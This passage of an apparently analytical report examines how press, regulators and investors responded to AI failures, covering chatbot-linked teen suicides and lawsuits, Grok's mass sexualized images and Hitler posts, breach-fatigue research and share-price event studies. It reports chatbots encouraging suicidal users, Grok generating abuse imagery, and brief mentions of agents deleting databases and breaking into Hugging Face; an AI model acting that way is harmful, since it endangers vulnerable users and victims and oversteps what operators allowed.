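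The data end before Grok's Hitler posts and almost two years before the autumn of 2026, when people in both parties were alarmed and both CNN and Fox News interviewed Coxon. The break-ins may have been harder to make partisan because an agent that attacks Hugging Face does not obviously favor either party.

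## Did stories about harmed people replace stories about strange chatbots?

Between 2023 and 2026, the press increasingly covered deaths and injuries that families blamed on chatbots, but these stories did not replace the ones about strange chatbots. Grok's Hitler posts became international news nine months after the first prominent lawsuit over a teenager's death. The earliest death case, in Belgium, drew less attention than the two lawsuits that followed, which conflicts with the idea that the first event of its kind gets the biggest reaction.

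### A death in Belgium

In late March 2023, about six weeks after the New York Times published Roose's conversation with Sydney, the Belgian newspaper La Libre published a widow's anonymous testimony. *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza* (2023) described how her husband had become very anxious about climate change, confided for six weeks in Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai, and then taken his own life. He was in his thirties and had two young children.

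La Libre reviewed the Belgian man's chat logs with the chatbot Eliza. According to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), he had come to believe that AI could solve the climate crisis, and Eliza's replies encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. The logs are good evidence of what Eliza wrote, but they can't confirm his widow's belief that he would still be alive without the chatbot, because his troubles had begun about two years earlier, according to The Brussels Times' *Belgian man commits suicide following exchanges with ChatGPT*.

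Belgium's state secretary for digitalization, Mathieu Michel, met the family and called the death "a grave precedent," Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reported. Chai said it would show a helpful text beneath unsafe conversations, according to *Grieving Widow Blames AI Chatbot for Husband's Suicide*. An official responded within days in this case, whereas the clearest mention of Sydney in the US Senate came nearly seven months after that episode.

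The story spread mostly through second- or third-hand reports. Newser's *Widow Blames Husband's Death on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) summarized a Vice article that drew on La Libre's. Some accounts also linked the story to the better-known ChatGPT. The Brussels Times put ChatGPT in its headline, although its article correctly identified the underlying model as GPT-J, an open-source model from another developer. OECD's *Belgian Man Dies by Suicide After AI Chatbot Encourages Self-Sacrifice* (2023) names GPT-J in its summary but calls the chatbot "ChatGPT-based" a few lines later.

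The AI Incident Database holds seven reports on the death, two more than on Replit's deleted database. Reporters covered the case, but there is no sign that it led to a lawsuit or investigation that would have given them a reason to return to it.

### Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, learned only afterward that he had been in a relationship with a chatbot modeled on a character from *Game of Thrones*, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. The chatbot was on Character.AI, an app for creating and talking to artificial characters.

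Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024. The New York Times first reported the 126-page complaint, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024). Garcia alleged that the company had made its product hypersexualized, knowingly marketed it to minors and failed to respond properly when her son mentioned self-harm. ABC News' *An AI chatbot pushed a teen to kill himself* quoted the last exchange in the filing, in which her son told the chatbot he would come home to it and it urged him to.

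CBS News reported that Character.AI called the death tragic and said it took users' safety very seriously, while Google denied any part in developing the app. In May 2025 the judge declined to dismiss the case, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. Such a ruling means the claims could succeed if the facts are proved, but it does not settle whether the chatbot caused the death.

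A court is now unlikely to decide that, because in January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not immediately available. By then Character.AI had stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

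### Adam Raine and OpenAI

The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in August 2025. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon began discussing suicidal thoughts with it. His parents allege that the product was defective, that it gave their son harmful information and encouragement, and that OpenAI put profit ahead of children's safety.

OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused his death. Thubron reported in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company attributed the death at least in part to his "misuse" of the product, because its terms forbid users to ask for advice about suicide. OpenAI also argued that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively. It said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, and that people he had asked for help ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's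 lawyer, called the answer "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was faulting the boy for using the chatbot the way it had programmed it to work.

The full chat logs are under seal, so outsiders can't check how either side chose its excerpts. OpenAI's account of his earlier difficulties, if accurate, would make it harder to attribute the death to ChatGPT alone, but it wouldn't address the complaint that a product used by many troubled teenagers should respond safely to them. Thubron reported that OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18 because of the suit.

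### Why the later deaths drew more attention

The three deaths differed in how much material they gave reporters.

| | Belgium, 2023 | Setzer, 2024 | Raine, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | An anonymous widow | A named mother, herself a lawyer | Named parents and their lawyer |
| Evidence in public | Chat logs that one newspaper had reviewed | A long complaint quoting the chats | A complaint quoting the chats, and OpenAI's answer |
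| Product | Chai, with about 5 million users | Character.AI | ChatGPT |
| Later news | Little | A ruling, copycat claims and a settlement | OpenAI's defense and more lawsuits |

A court filing gives every newsroom the same quotations at once, so reporters don't have to wait for a family to share its records. La Libre, by contrast, had private access to the Belgian logs, and other outlets could do little more than repeat its story. A filing also leads to later stories, because defendants must answer it and judges must rule.

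The larger audience for chatbots mattered too. By December 2025, nearly a third of American teenagers used chatbots every day, according to the Pew Research Center survey that Duffy cites. A parent reading about Raine could easily have a child who used the same product, whereas few readers in 2023 would have heard of Chai. The victims' ages may also explain part of the difference, since the Belgian was an adult and the other two were children. The three cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

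### Does a named victim move people more?

Psychologists have studied a related pattern called the identifiable victim effect, in which people help a particular person more readily than an unidentified person in equal need. Small and Loewenstein tested a minimal version in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* (2003). In a laboratory game, participants gave more to someone who had lost money if the recipient had already been selected than if the recipient would be selected later. In a field experiment, people gave more to a housing charity when it had already chosen a family from a list than when it was about to choose one. In both cases, donors did not learn who the family was.

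In a later experiment that added a name and a story, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic gave people $5 and invited them to donate some of it (*Sympathy and Callousness*, 2007). Those who read about a seven-year-old girl in Mali gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14.

Later estimates of the effect are much smaller. Lee and Feeley's *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) combined 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. By this estimate, identifying the victim explains about 0.25% of the variation in helping (0.05 squared). The effect was stronger when the victim was a child shown in a photograph and people did not hold the child responsible for being in need.

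In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), Maier, Wong and Feldman then found signs that journals had favored positive results. They also repeated parts of the 2007 research with about 1,000 people, who made hypothetical donations. Whether the victim was identified explained essentially none of the variation in what people offered, with 0.3% of the variation as the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Hypothetical gifts may be a poor guide to real ones, but the study makes it hard to treat the effect as large and dependable.

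This research gives only modest support to the idea that naming the victims made the later cases bigger news. If selecting a victim is enough to produce sympathy, as the 2003 experiments suggest, the Belgian's anonymity should not have reduced sympathy for him much. Findings about donors also may not apply to editors, since a photograph and a mother willing to be interviewed are useful to a television producer even if they make viewers no more generous. The finding about responsibility is relevant to OpenAI's defense, because an audience that accepted the company's claim of misuse might feel less sympathy for the family.

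### Grok's sexualized images

The image scandal of January 2026 had far more victims, most of whom the public could not name. According to Virginia's later lawsuit, xAI opened Grok's image generation and editing tools to all users in December 2025. Users on X could post a photograph of someone and ask Grok to undress them or put them in a sexualized pose. Some of the pictures showed children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualized images on X between December 29 and January 8, or around 270,000 a day. Virginia cites the three million figure, according to Libnanews' *Grok*. Vergnolle, linking to the Center, gives a figure of at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children, or about 0.8% of the total. Both figures are researchers' estimates, and no court has examined the images one by one.

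A second study, by AI Forensics, examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between December 25 and January 1. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that 53% of the images contained people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of these people appeared to be women. About 2% appeared to be 18 or younger, but Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the group includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. Light clothing also doesn't prove that anyone had altered a real person's picture. The study therefore supports the claim that such images were common but can't confirm either of the Center's totals.

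The company at first dismissed the criticism, accusing the traditional media of lying when it answered Reuters, and Musk posted laughing emojis, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. "This is not spicy. This is illegal," a European Commission spokesman said on January 5 in response to the marketing of Grok's "spicy mode".

Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok. The company then restricted image generation to paying users. Virginia says this "simply made that generation profitable," Rankin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. X also announced changes to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes. Virginia alleges that these announcements were misleading because the separate Grok app and website still allowed such edits.

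### Where the investigations stand

By October 2026, nine months into its investigation of X, the British regulator Ofcom had gathered its evidence and was considering whether X had broken the law. If it has reasonable grounds to believe so, its next step is to issue a provisional finding, which X can contest.

Ofcom had no power to investigate images made in the standalone Grok service, because the Online Safety Act doesn't fully cover chatbots. It still pressed the company into making changes there, including a block on images of real people in revealing clothes and limits on pornographic content for UK users. The restrictions may have been incomplete. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* noted that Reuters had found Grok still making sexualized images even when told the subjects had not consented.

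The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* reports that the European Commission ordered X to keep all its internal documents on Grok through the end of 2026. The Commission then opened its own formal case on January 26, partly about whether X assessed Grok's risks before adding it to the platform. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission had not announced an outcome by early December.

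French police and Europol searched X's Paris office on February 3. Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20, and prosecutors later passed the case to investigating judges, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Prosecutors want the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation.

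California opened an investigation into xAI on January 14, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later it ordered the company to stop the creation and distribution of the images, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026). There is no known result. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation of its consumer protection law.

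The company, which had by then renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, responded that sexual images of minors were "abhorrent" and blamed "bad actors" for evading its protections. It also sued one of its users for making sexual images of real people, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. In its lawsuit, Virginia disputes the company's explanation and cites published instructions for Grok to "assume good intent." The instructions suggest that the company had chosen permissive settings, but no court has yet decided whether that choice was illegal.

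### The images and the Hitler posts

Grok's posts in July 2025 and its images six months later came from the same company and appeared on the same network, but the official response to the images was much stronger.

| | Antisemitic posts, July 2025 | Sexualized images, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main victims | Jews as a group, and one named commentator | Real people in photographs, mostly women, some of them children |
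| Blocks | A Turkish court blocked some content | Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans |
| Formal investigations | One in Turkey, by Ankara's chief prosecutor | UK, EU and California within the month |
| Known suits by US states | None | Virginia and Oregon |

Simple habituation would predict the opposite. But the law also treated the two episodes differently, so this doesn't prove that officials cared more about individuals than about a group. Vergnolle describes sexual images of children as the kind of content whose illegality is "least in doubt," which makes the case easier for a regulator to bring.

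The two episodes also can't be fully separated. The French investigation covered both Holocaust denial by Grok and the sexualized images, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Regulators who had spent the autumn asking X about antisemitism may have acted faster in January because they already distrusted its answers, which would mean that repetition strengthened the official reaction.

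### Did attention move or decline?

Attention spread to a wider range of harms, and no single kind dominated throughout. Grok's posts got heavy coverage in July 2025 despite the death cases, and the agent break-ins dominated AI news that summer despite the image scandal. This is consistent with the OECD's finding that themes in AI incident coverage rise and fall at different times. Court cases also continue while the press covers other stories. On October 16, 2026, while news of the break-ins was still frequent, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits against OpenAI.

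One lawsuit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April. His parents allege that ChatGPT's replies led him from Stoic philosophy toward nihilism, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They also allege that nobody alerted them in the 23 days between a conversation about suicide and his death. The family says the police identified his long philosophical conversations with AI as a contributing factor. No court has tested these claims yet.

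Some headlines show that lawsuits over deaths had become familiar. When a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide in June 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* described the case as part of "mounting litigation." *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) began its summary with "Yet another parent." But CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, apparently about the same suit, presented it as one woman's story and didn't use "another" in the headline.

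Coverage of these suits could be a better test of habituation than the comparison between Sydney and Grok, because the suits involve the same company, the same product and, in many cases, the same harm. Nobody is known to have compared that coverage, though. The word "another" suggests that a new suit was less surprising by mid-2026, but a technology site, a legal news service and a national broadcaster all still reported it.

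## What does data breach fatigue show about getting used to failures?

In a data breach, outsiders obtain personal information that an organization holds about its customers, patients or employees. Breaches have been frequent for two decades, so researchers know more about reactions to them than to any other repeated failure of technology. Breach fatigue is the idea that people respond less to news or notices of breaches as these become more familiar. There is good evidence that people get tired of protecting themselves, but much less evidence that they stop caring. Governments also kept passing breach laws while commentators worried that the public had grown numb.

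### Caring less, doing less and feeling helpless

People may throw away a breach notice unread for different reasons. One may no longer mind that strangers have the information, another may mind but lack the energy to change one more password, and a third may be very worried but believe that nothing would help. Only the first has become habituated. A researcher who counts how many customers left the company can't tell these people apart, just as one who counts articles about AI failures can't tell boredom from discouragement.

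### What customers do after a breach

Ablon, Heaton and colleagues surveyed 2,038 American adults for the research organization RAND in May and June 2015 (*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information*, 2016). About 26% recalled receiving a breach notice in the past year, and roughly half of those had received more than one. The 998 people who had ever received a notice answered questions about their latest one.

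| Response to the latest breach | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped dealing with the company | 11% |
| Gave it less business | 23% |
| Changed a password or PIN | 51% |
| Accepted free credit monitoring or other help, if offered | 62% |
| Took no protective action | 22% |
| Were satisfied with the company's response | 77% |

Ablon and colleagues suggested that customers either were not put off by breaches or were "becoming desensitized to them." Their figures can also be read less gloomily. Most people did something to protect themselves, and the share who accepted help was far above earlier estimates of 10% to 29%, although some respondents may have misremembered. Satisfaction was also high, which suggests that many customers stayed because they thought the company had handled the breach well.

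Some customers who stayed had little choice. Respondents were less likely to take business away from a company that had lost their health information (27%) than from one that had lost their credit card details (37%). Yet people whose health information was involved put the typical cost of the breach at $1,000, twice the figure for all those who reported a cost. One respondent explained, "I cannot change my health insurance." Changing insurers or doctors is much harder than changing shops, which probably explains the difference.

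Inertia may explain part of the rest. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (2024) argues that people often stay with a service even when leaving would involve almost no trouble or expense. They would stay after a first breach as well as a tenth, so a low departure rate is a sign of fatigue only if it used to be higher.

RAND's survey can't show whether it was higher at another time, because the survey was taken at a single point. The survey also relied on memory, and people who had stopped paying attention to breach notices might not recall receiving them. The questions about the latest breach would then miss the most fatigued people.

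Other research doesn't show a clear trend either. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) cites earlier work in which victims often ignored notices, but also a more recent study in which 88% of victims said they had changed their passwords. RAND's figure was much lower, at 51%, though the two studies covered different people and breaches. Surveys may also miss less visible reactions. *(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (2020) cites one study in which customers spent significantly less at a retailer after a breach, and a separate survey in which only a minority said they would stop doing business with a breached company.

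### Where the weariness comes from

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, popularized the related term "security fatigue," meaning weariness or reluctance to deal with computer security. Its researchers Brian Stanton, Mary Theofanos and colleagues interviewed ordinary computer users and found that most felt overwhelmed, although they hadn't been looking for fatigue, according to NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly*. Some interviewees doubted they could protect their data when large organizations so often failed to protect theirs. The researchers linked the weariness to resignation and a feeling of having lost control.

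Most of the complaints were about chores, such as remembering passwords and being locked out of accounts. Many interviewees did not know anyone who had been hacked. BreachExchange's *How 'Security Fatigue' Affects Our Choices Online*, a mailing-list post, dates the 40 interviews to January through March 2011, more than five years before the study appeared. Internet Society's *'Security Fatigue' Complicates the Battle Against Data Breaches* nevertheless used the study to discuss public numbness after Yahoo announced a breach. Complaints about passwords in 2011 are poor evidence of how the public felt about the huge breaches that came later.

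In *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, Choi, Park and Jung (2018) surveyed 324 internet users to try to separate privacy fatigue from privacy concern. They measured fatigue as a combination of emotional exhaustion and cynicism, and found that it had a stronger effect on people's privacy behavior than concern did. People who are careless about their privacy may therefore be worried about it but have given up trying to protect it.

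That ranking may not hold everywhere. *Online Privacy Fatigue*, a review of 23 studies, includes a Chinese survey of 426 app users in which concern had the larger effect on what people were willing to disclose. A German survey of 1,008 people found that resigned users protected themselves less and mistrustful users more. Nearly all the studies in the review surveyed people only once, so they can show that tired people behave differently from others, but not that a series of breaches made them tired.

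The clearest evidence of habituation comes from studies of computer security warnings. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers scanned people's brains while repeatedly showing them the same warnings. The brain's response weakened at the second showing and fell further with each repetition. In another experiment, people who recognized a warning from a trusted website were less likely to read a similar one on a different site. Attention recovered after a period without the warnings.

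These experiments nearly hold seriousness constant because they repeat the same message. In news of AI failures, by contrast, each episode has new details, and months may pass between episodes. If attention to news recovers in the same way, those gaps would undo some of the habituation.

### Ten years with the same people

No known study of data breach fatigue has followed the same people through a series of breaches. The closest substitute is *From Neglect to Resignation*, a study of phone privacy by Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026). They interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and tried to interview them again in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Twenty-five completed the final round.

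At first the participants saw little wrong with letting an app use their contacts or location, because the app seemed to need them. They became more watchful when advertisements began to reflect their searches and conversations. Some separated their accounts or gave the apps misleading information. Eventually they realized that AI could combine everyday data about them into a profile and that refusing one permission would hardly affect it, and they became resigned.

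The participants started out calm, became alarmed and then lost hope of doing anything about it, whereas habituation would have taken them from alarm to calm. Meng and colleagues reject the idea that resignation was a "simple loss of concern." The group was small, and the researchers recruited it partly through their own contacts, so the study can show that this happens but not how common it is. Constant tracking is also a different experience from a series of separate breaches.

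### Did investors get used to breaches?

Share prices provide a longer record, and investors can respond to a breach without having to remember passwords or find a new doctor. Researchers usually measure the abnormal return, the part of a share's price change that overall market movement does not explain.

Schatz and Bashroush, in *The Impact Of Repeated Data Breach Events On Organisations' Market Value*, compared two breaches at each of 25 companies between 2005 and 2013. Over the five trading days around the announcement, the average abnormal return was −2.38% for the earlier breach and −0.16% for the later one. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074; if there were no real difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time), so the result is consistent with investors getting used to breaches but does not establish it.

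One company, the hotel group Wyndham, had a large influence on the result. It lost 22% around its earlier breach, in February 2009, and without it the average for the earlier breaches shrinks to −1.55%. The number of companies with negative returns also fell only slightly, from 18 to 16 of 25. Schatz and Bashroush note that companies may have improved their security or replaced executives between breaches, which could have reassured investors. The study also didn't match the two breaches for severity.

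Gordon, Loeb and Zhou found in 2011 that breaches affected share prices less after the attacks of September 11, 2001, than before, according to *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed. Maréchal and colleagues found no pattern over time in the market's reaction to incidents from 2012 to 2022. Data breaches still cost companies an average of 1.3% of their market value, and incidents at healthcare companies cost 5.2%. Other research has found weaker reactions in the 2010s than in the decade before, so it remains unsettled whether investors now react less. Even a clear decline would not prove indifference, since investors might have learned that most breaches do little lasting damage to a company.

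### Laws that don't depend on outrage

By March 2016, 47 US states had laws requiring companies to notify people whose personal information had been lost or stolen, according to Ablon and colleagues. The other three (Alabama, New Mexico and South Dakota) had followed by 2018. A federal law had stalled, so states passed their own. In the European Union, only telecom companies had a general duty to notify people until the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) extended it to organizations of all kinds. The GDPR also allows heavy fines.

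Notification laws are meant to help people protect themselves and to make carelessness more expensive for companies. Ablon and colleagues worried that the second purpose was failing, because a company that keeps 89% of its affected customers has little reason to change. But a breached company also has to pay for investigation, repairs, notices, call centers and lawyers, and it faces most of these costs even if every customer ignores the notice.

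A legal duty can therefore outlast the alarm that helped create it. The existing law applied automatically to each new breach, even if public outrage did not grow, and legislators could amend it later, as California did in October 2015 when it standardized the wording of notices. The laws may even have contributed to fatigue, because they greatly increased the number of notices people received.

The public's reaction could still matter. A legislature may need an alarmed public to pass the first law, even if regulators can enforce it without one.

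### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like data breaches, AI failures are frequent and usually harm someone else, and most people can do little about them. Resignation is therefore a plausible reason for a muted public response to AI misbehavior, and some AI users already express it about their data. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) identifies a group of resigned users, one of whom wrote, "At some point, I gave up." Another found it "scary" that AI might have access to so much information, so resigned users were not always calm. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found milder resignation among users of AI companions, some of whom had decided that the risk was unavoidable or not worth the emotional energy.

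The comparison with data breaches is weaker for public spectacles like Sydney and Grok's Hitler posts. A breach notice is dull, concerns the recipient personally and usually means a chore, while a story about a chatbot declaring its love is entertaining and doesn't require the reader to do anything. If the weariness in NIST's interviews came mostly from chores, readers of chatbot stories have much less reason to feel it. They may still get bored, but research on passwords and breach notices can't show how quickly.

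The research on warnings applies better to people who use coding agents. Someone who must approve an agent's actions sees similar requests many times a day, and will probably read the hundredth less carefully than the first. This could make deletions like the one at PocketOS more likely, but it doesn't explain how the public reacts when an agent destroys something.

Data breaches also differ from AI misbehavior in who gets blamed. In a typical breach, an outside criminal shares the blame with the company that failed to protect the data. When Grok praised Hitler, the product at fault was xAI's own, which should make it easier for people to direct their anger at the company. The attack on Hugging Face has elements of both, since it was a breach by an outside attacker, but the attacker was another company's AI system. Hardly any individuals were notified that their data had been taken.

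A duty to report every loss of control over an AI system, similar to the duty to report data breaches, would add many minor cases to the public record. This could lower the number of articles per episode even if editors and readers cared as much as before, so that number may be a poor measure of the reaction to AI.

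## Did publicized misbehavior cost the companies money?

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on February 8, 2023, after its chatbot Bard made an error in an advertisement. It lost at least $70 billion on February 26, 2024, after the outcry over Gemini's images. On both days investors seem to have worried more about Google's position in search than about the chatbot's conduct. Most later episodes involved companies without publicly traded shares, so any losses are much harder to measure.

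### How an event study works

The research on investors' reactions to data breaches relied on event studies. An event study compares a share's actual return with the return it would probably have had without the event:

AR = R − (a + b × Rm)

AR is the abnormal return. R is the share's actual return, the percentage change in its price, and Rm is the return of the market, usually measured by a broad index such as the S&P 500. The share tends to return a when the market doesn't move, and b is how strongly it follows the market. A share with a b of 1.5 tends to rise 1.5% when the market rises 1%. Researchers estimate a and b from the share's returns in a period before the event.

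Alphabet's shares closed at $138.75 on February 26, 2024, down 4.5%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. The previous close must therefore have been about $145.29 (138.75 / 0.955), which gives:

R = (138.75 − 145.29) / 145.29 = −4.5%

The major indexes were relatively stable, Nairametrics (2024) reported, so nearly all of that fall was abnormal.

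Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* has figures for a longer period, starting when Google paused the images on February 22. Alphabet's shares fell 5.4% over that period and the S&P 500 fell 0.3%. With a set to 0 and b to 1 for simplicity:

AR = −5.4% − (0 + 1 × −0.3%) = −5.1%

Alphabet's abnormal return was −4.8% when measured against the Nasdaq Composite, which fell 0.6%. Alphabet was worth $1.798 trillion at the start, so the abnormal loss was roughly $86 billion to $92 billion, somewhat less than the headline loss of $96.9 billion.

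Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return. They then check whether it is larger than the share's ordinary fluctuations. For example, if Alphabet's daily abnormal return usually stayed within 1.5 points of zero, a drop of 4.5 points would probably not be due to chance.

The choice of index can distort the result. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), by the consultancy Brattle, discusses how bad news about one company can raise a rival's share price. An index that includes the rival then rises too, which makes the first company's loss look bigger than it was. A very large company's loss can look smaller than it was, because the company's own fall lowers the index. For example, a company that makes up 4% of an index and falls 5.4% lowers the index by about 0.2 percentage points.

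Even a clear abnormal return shows only that investors changed their minds about the company. If several pieces of news came out on the same day, the calculation can't separate their effects.

### Alphabet and Microsoft

Google announced its Bard chatbot on Monday, February 6, 2023. In an advertisement, Bard gave a wrong answer about which satellite first photographed a planet outside the solar system, an error Reuters was the first to point out. That Wednesday, Alphabet's shares fell as much as 9% before closing down 7.68%, according to The National (2023). Coulter and Bensinger reported in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* that trading volume was nearly three times its 50-day average.

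They also reported that a company event had "failed to dazzle" and that investors feared Google was losing ground to Microsoft, which had launched Bing Chat the day before. Reuters (2023) reported that Microsoft's shares rose around 3% that Wednesday before giving up some of the gain. Fortune's *A robot's $100 billion error* (Bove, 2023) also presented the mistake as part of a race to get AI products to market.

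The error was trivial and hurt nobody. A $100 billion loss makes more sense if investors took the error as a sign that Google was unprepared for a threat to its main business. Even after Wednesday's fall, Alphabet's shares were up about 6% for the year, because they had risen 15% before it (1.15 × 0.923 = 1.06).

After the controversy over Gemini's images, Alphabet's shares fell on a Monday, four days after Google had paused the feature. Investors reacting only to the offensive pictures could have sold the week before. Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings* connected the fall to the search business. It quoted a note by Melius Research analyst Ben Reitzes, who warned that people might come to see Google as "an unreliable source for AI," which would give competitors an opening. Nairametrics also mentioned the chatbot's refusal to say whether Hitler or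 Elon Musk had been worse for history, so investors may have been reacting to more than the images.

Estimates of the loss on that Monday range from about $70 billion in Asia Business Daily to $90 billion in Nairametrics. A fall of 4.5% from roughly $1.8 trillion would be about $81 billion.

| | Bard's error | Gemini's images |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the main fall | February 8, 2023 | February 26, 2024 |
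| Fall at the close | 7.68% | 4.5% |
| Reported loss that day | About $100 billion | $70 billion to $90 billion |
| What had gone wrong | A wrong answer about astronomy | Historically false and offensive pictures |
| Competing explanation | A weak event and Microsoft's new chatbot | Fear that AI would draw users away from Google search |

Google's share price fell less after the Gemini failure than after the one in February 2023, even though the Gemini failure was more offensive. Investors may have become less sensitive to mistakes by Google's AI, but the size of the competitive threat also differed. In February 2023 Microsoft had just launched a direct challenge to Google's search business, and Google faced no comparable launch in the week of Gemini's pause.

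Microsoft's shares in the week of the Sydney transcripts would be a useful comparison, but nobody is known to have published an abnormal return for them. The episode had no single date, and a period long enough to cover all the transcripts and news stories would also include unrelated news about Microsoft. It also isn't obvious which way investors should have reacted. The transcripts showed that Microsoft couldn't fully control its chatbot, but also that the chatbot was remarkably fluent and that testers wanted to use it more.

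### Studies of many incidents

*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) is an event study of 120 AI service failures at listed companies. The failures reduced the companies' value on average, and small companies' shares fell more than large companies' shares. Accuracy failures had the largest effect, followed by safety, privacy and fairness failures.

This ranking fits the two Alphabet cases, because Bard's error was about accuracy and the complaint about Gemini's images was largely about fairness. It suggests that investors care most about whether a product works. But an inaccurate product can both harm users and drive them away, so the ranking doesn't fully separate investors' concern about harm from their concern about sales.

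Song and colleagues also found that more recent failures had a stronger negative effect than earlier ones. If investors had been getting used to AI failures, the effect should have weakened. AI had probably become more important to the companies' business over time, which would make each failure more expensive even if investors were no more alarmed. The study appeared in November 2024, too early to include Grok's Hitler posts, the database deletions or the agent break-ins.

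*The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence* (Chinchankar, 2022), an undergraduate research paper at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, is an earlier and much smaller study. It examined the shares of ten large American technology companies on the days when news broke about bias in their AI, and found no consistent, statistically significant abnormal returns. Ten companies are too few to rule out a modest loss, but the result is consistent with the later ranking, in which fairness came last. The study also found no sign of a severe early reaction by investors to biased AI that could have weakened later.

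Durongkadej, Hu and Wang (2024), in *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?*, reported a far larger effect, an average cumulative abnormal loss of 21.04% after AI incidents. Their study covered only five American financial companies, so one or two with serious troubles of their own could have strongly affected the average. Companies with AI incidents also had higher bankruptcy risk and weaker cash flow than others. The incidents may have contributed to this, or weak companies may have had more incidents.

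Research on corporate misconduct in general suggests that investors respond to how severe an event is. Muktadir-Al-Mukit (2026) examined 44,859 news items about environmental, social and governance incidents and found losses of up to $89.78 million in market value. Investors reacted more strongly when the news mattered to the company's finances and when it appeared in influential media, especially if the incident was severe. Alphabet lost more than 1,000 times as much as that maximum on the day of Bard's error. Alphabet is far bigger than most companies, which accounts for some of the gap, but a harmless mistake in an advertisement is unlikely to account for the rest.

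The finding about influential media makes it harder to compare share price reactions over time. If newspapers covered later AI failures less prominently, share prices might react less even if investors judged each failure as harshly as before.

### Expected failures

A smaller fall in the share price may also mean that investors already thought the failure was likely. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance of a failure that would cost a company $10 billion. The share price already reflects the expected cost of $1 billion, so the failure reduces the company's value by another $9 billion. If they had put the chance at 50%, the company's value would already have been $5 billion lower and would fall by only $5 billion more. The failure costs $10 billion in both cases, but an event study would measure a smaller loss in the second.

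More companies are warning investors about AI risks. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as such a risk in their annual reports, and by 2025, 72% did, according to Conference Board figures cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites research by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices reacted less to incidents when the company had already disclosed the relevant AI risk. Any weaker reaction in later years could therefore be due to investors being better informed.

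The warnings are often general, though, and leave out many kinds of harm. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to the filings of the companies involved, checking whether each company had disclosed the relevant type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. For half of the incidents, the company had done neither. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of failures such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the information people rely on or to democratic processes.

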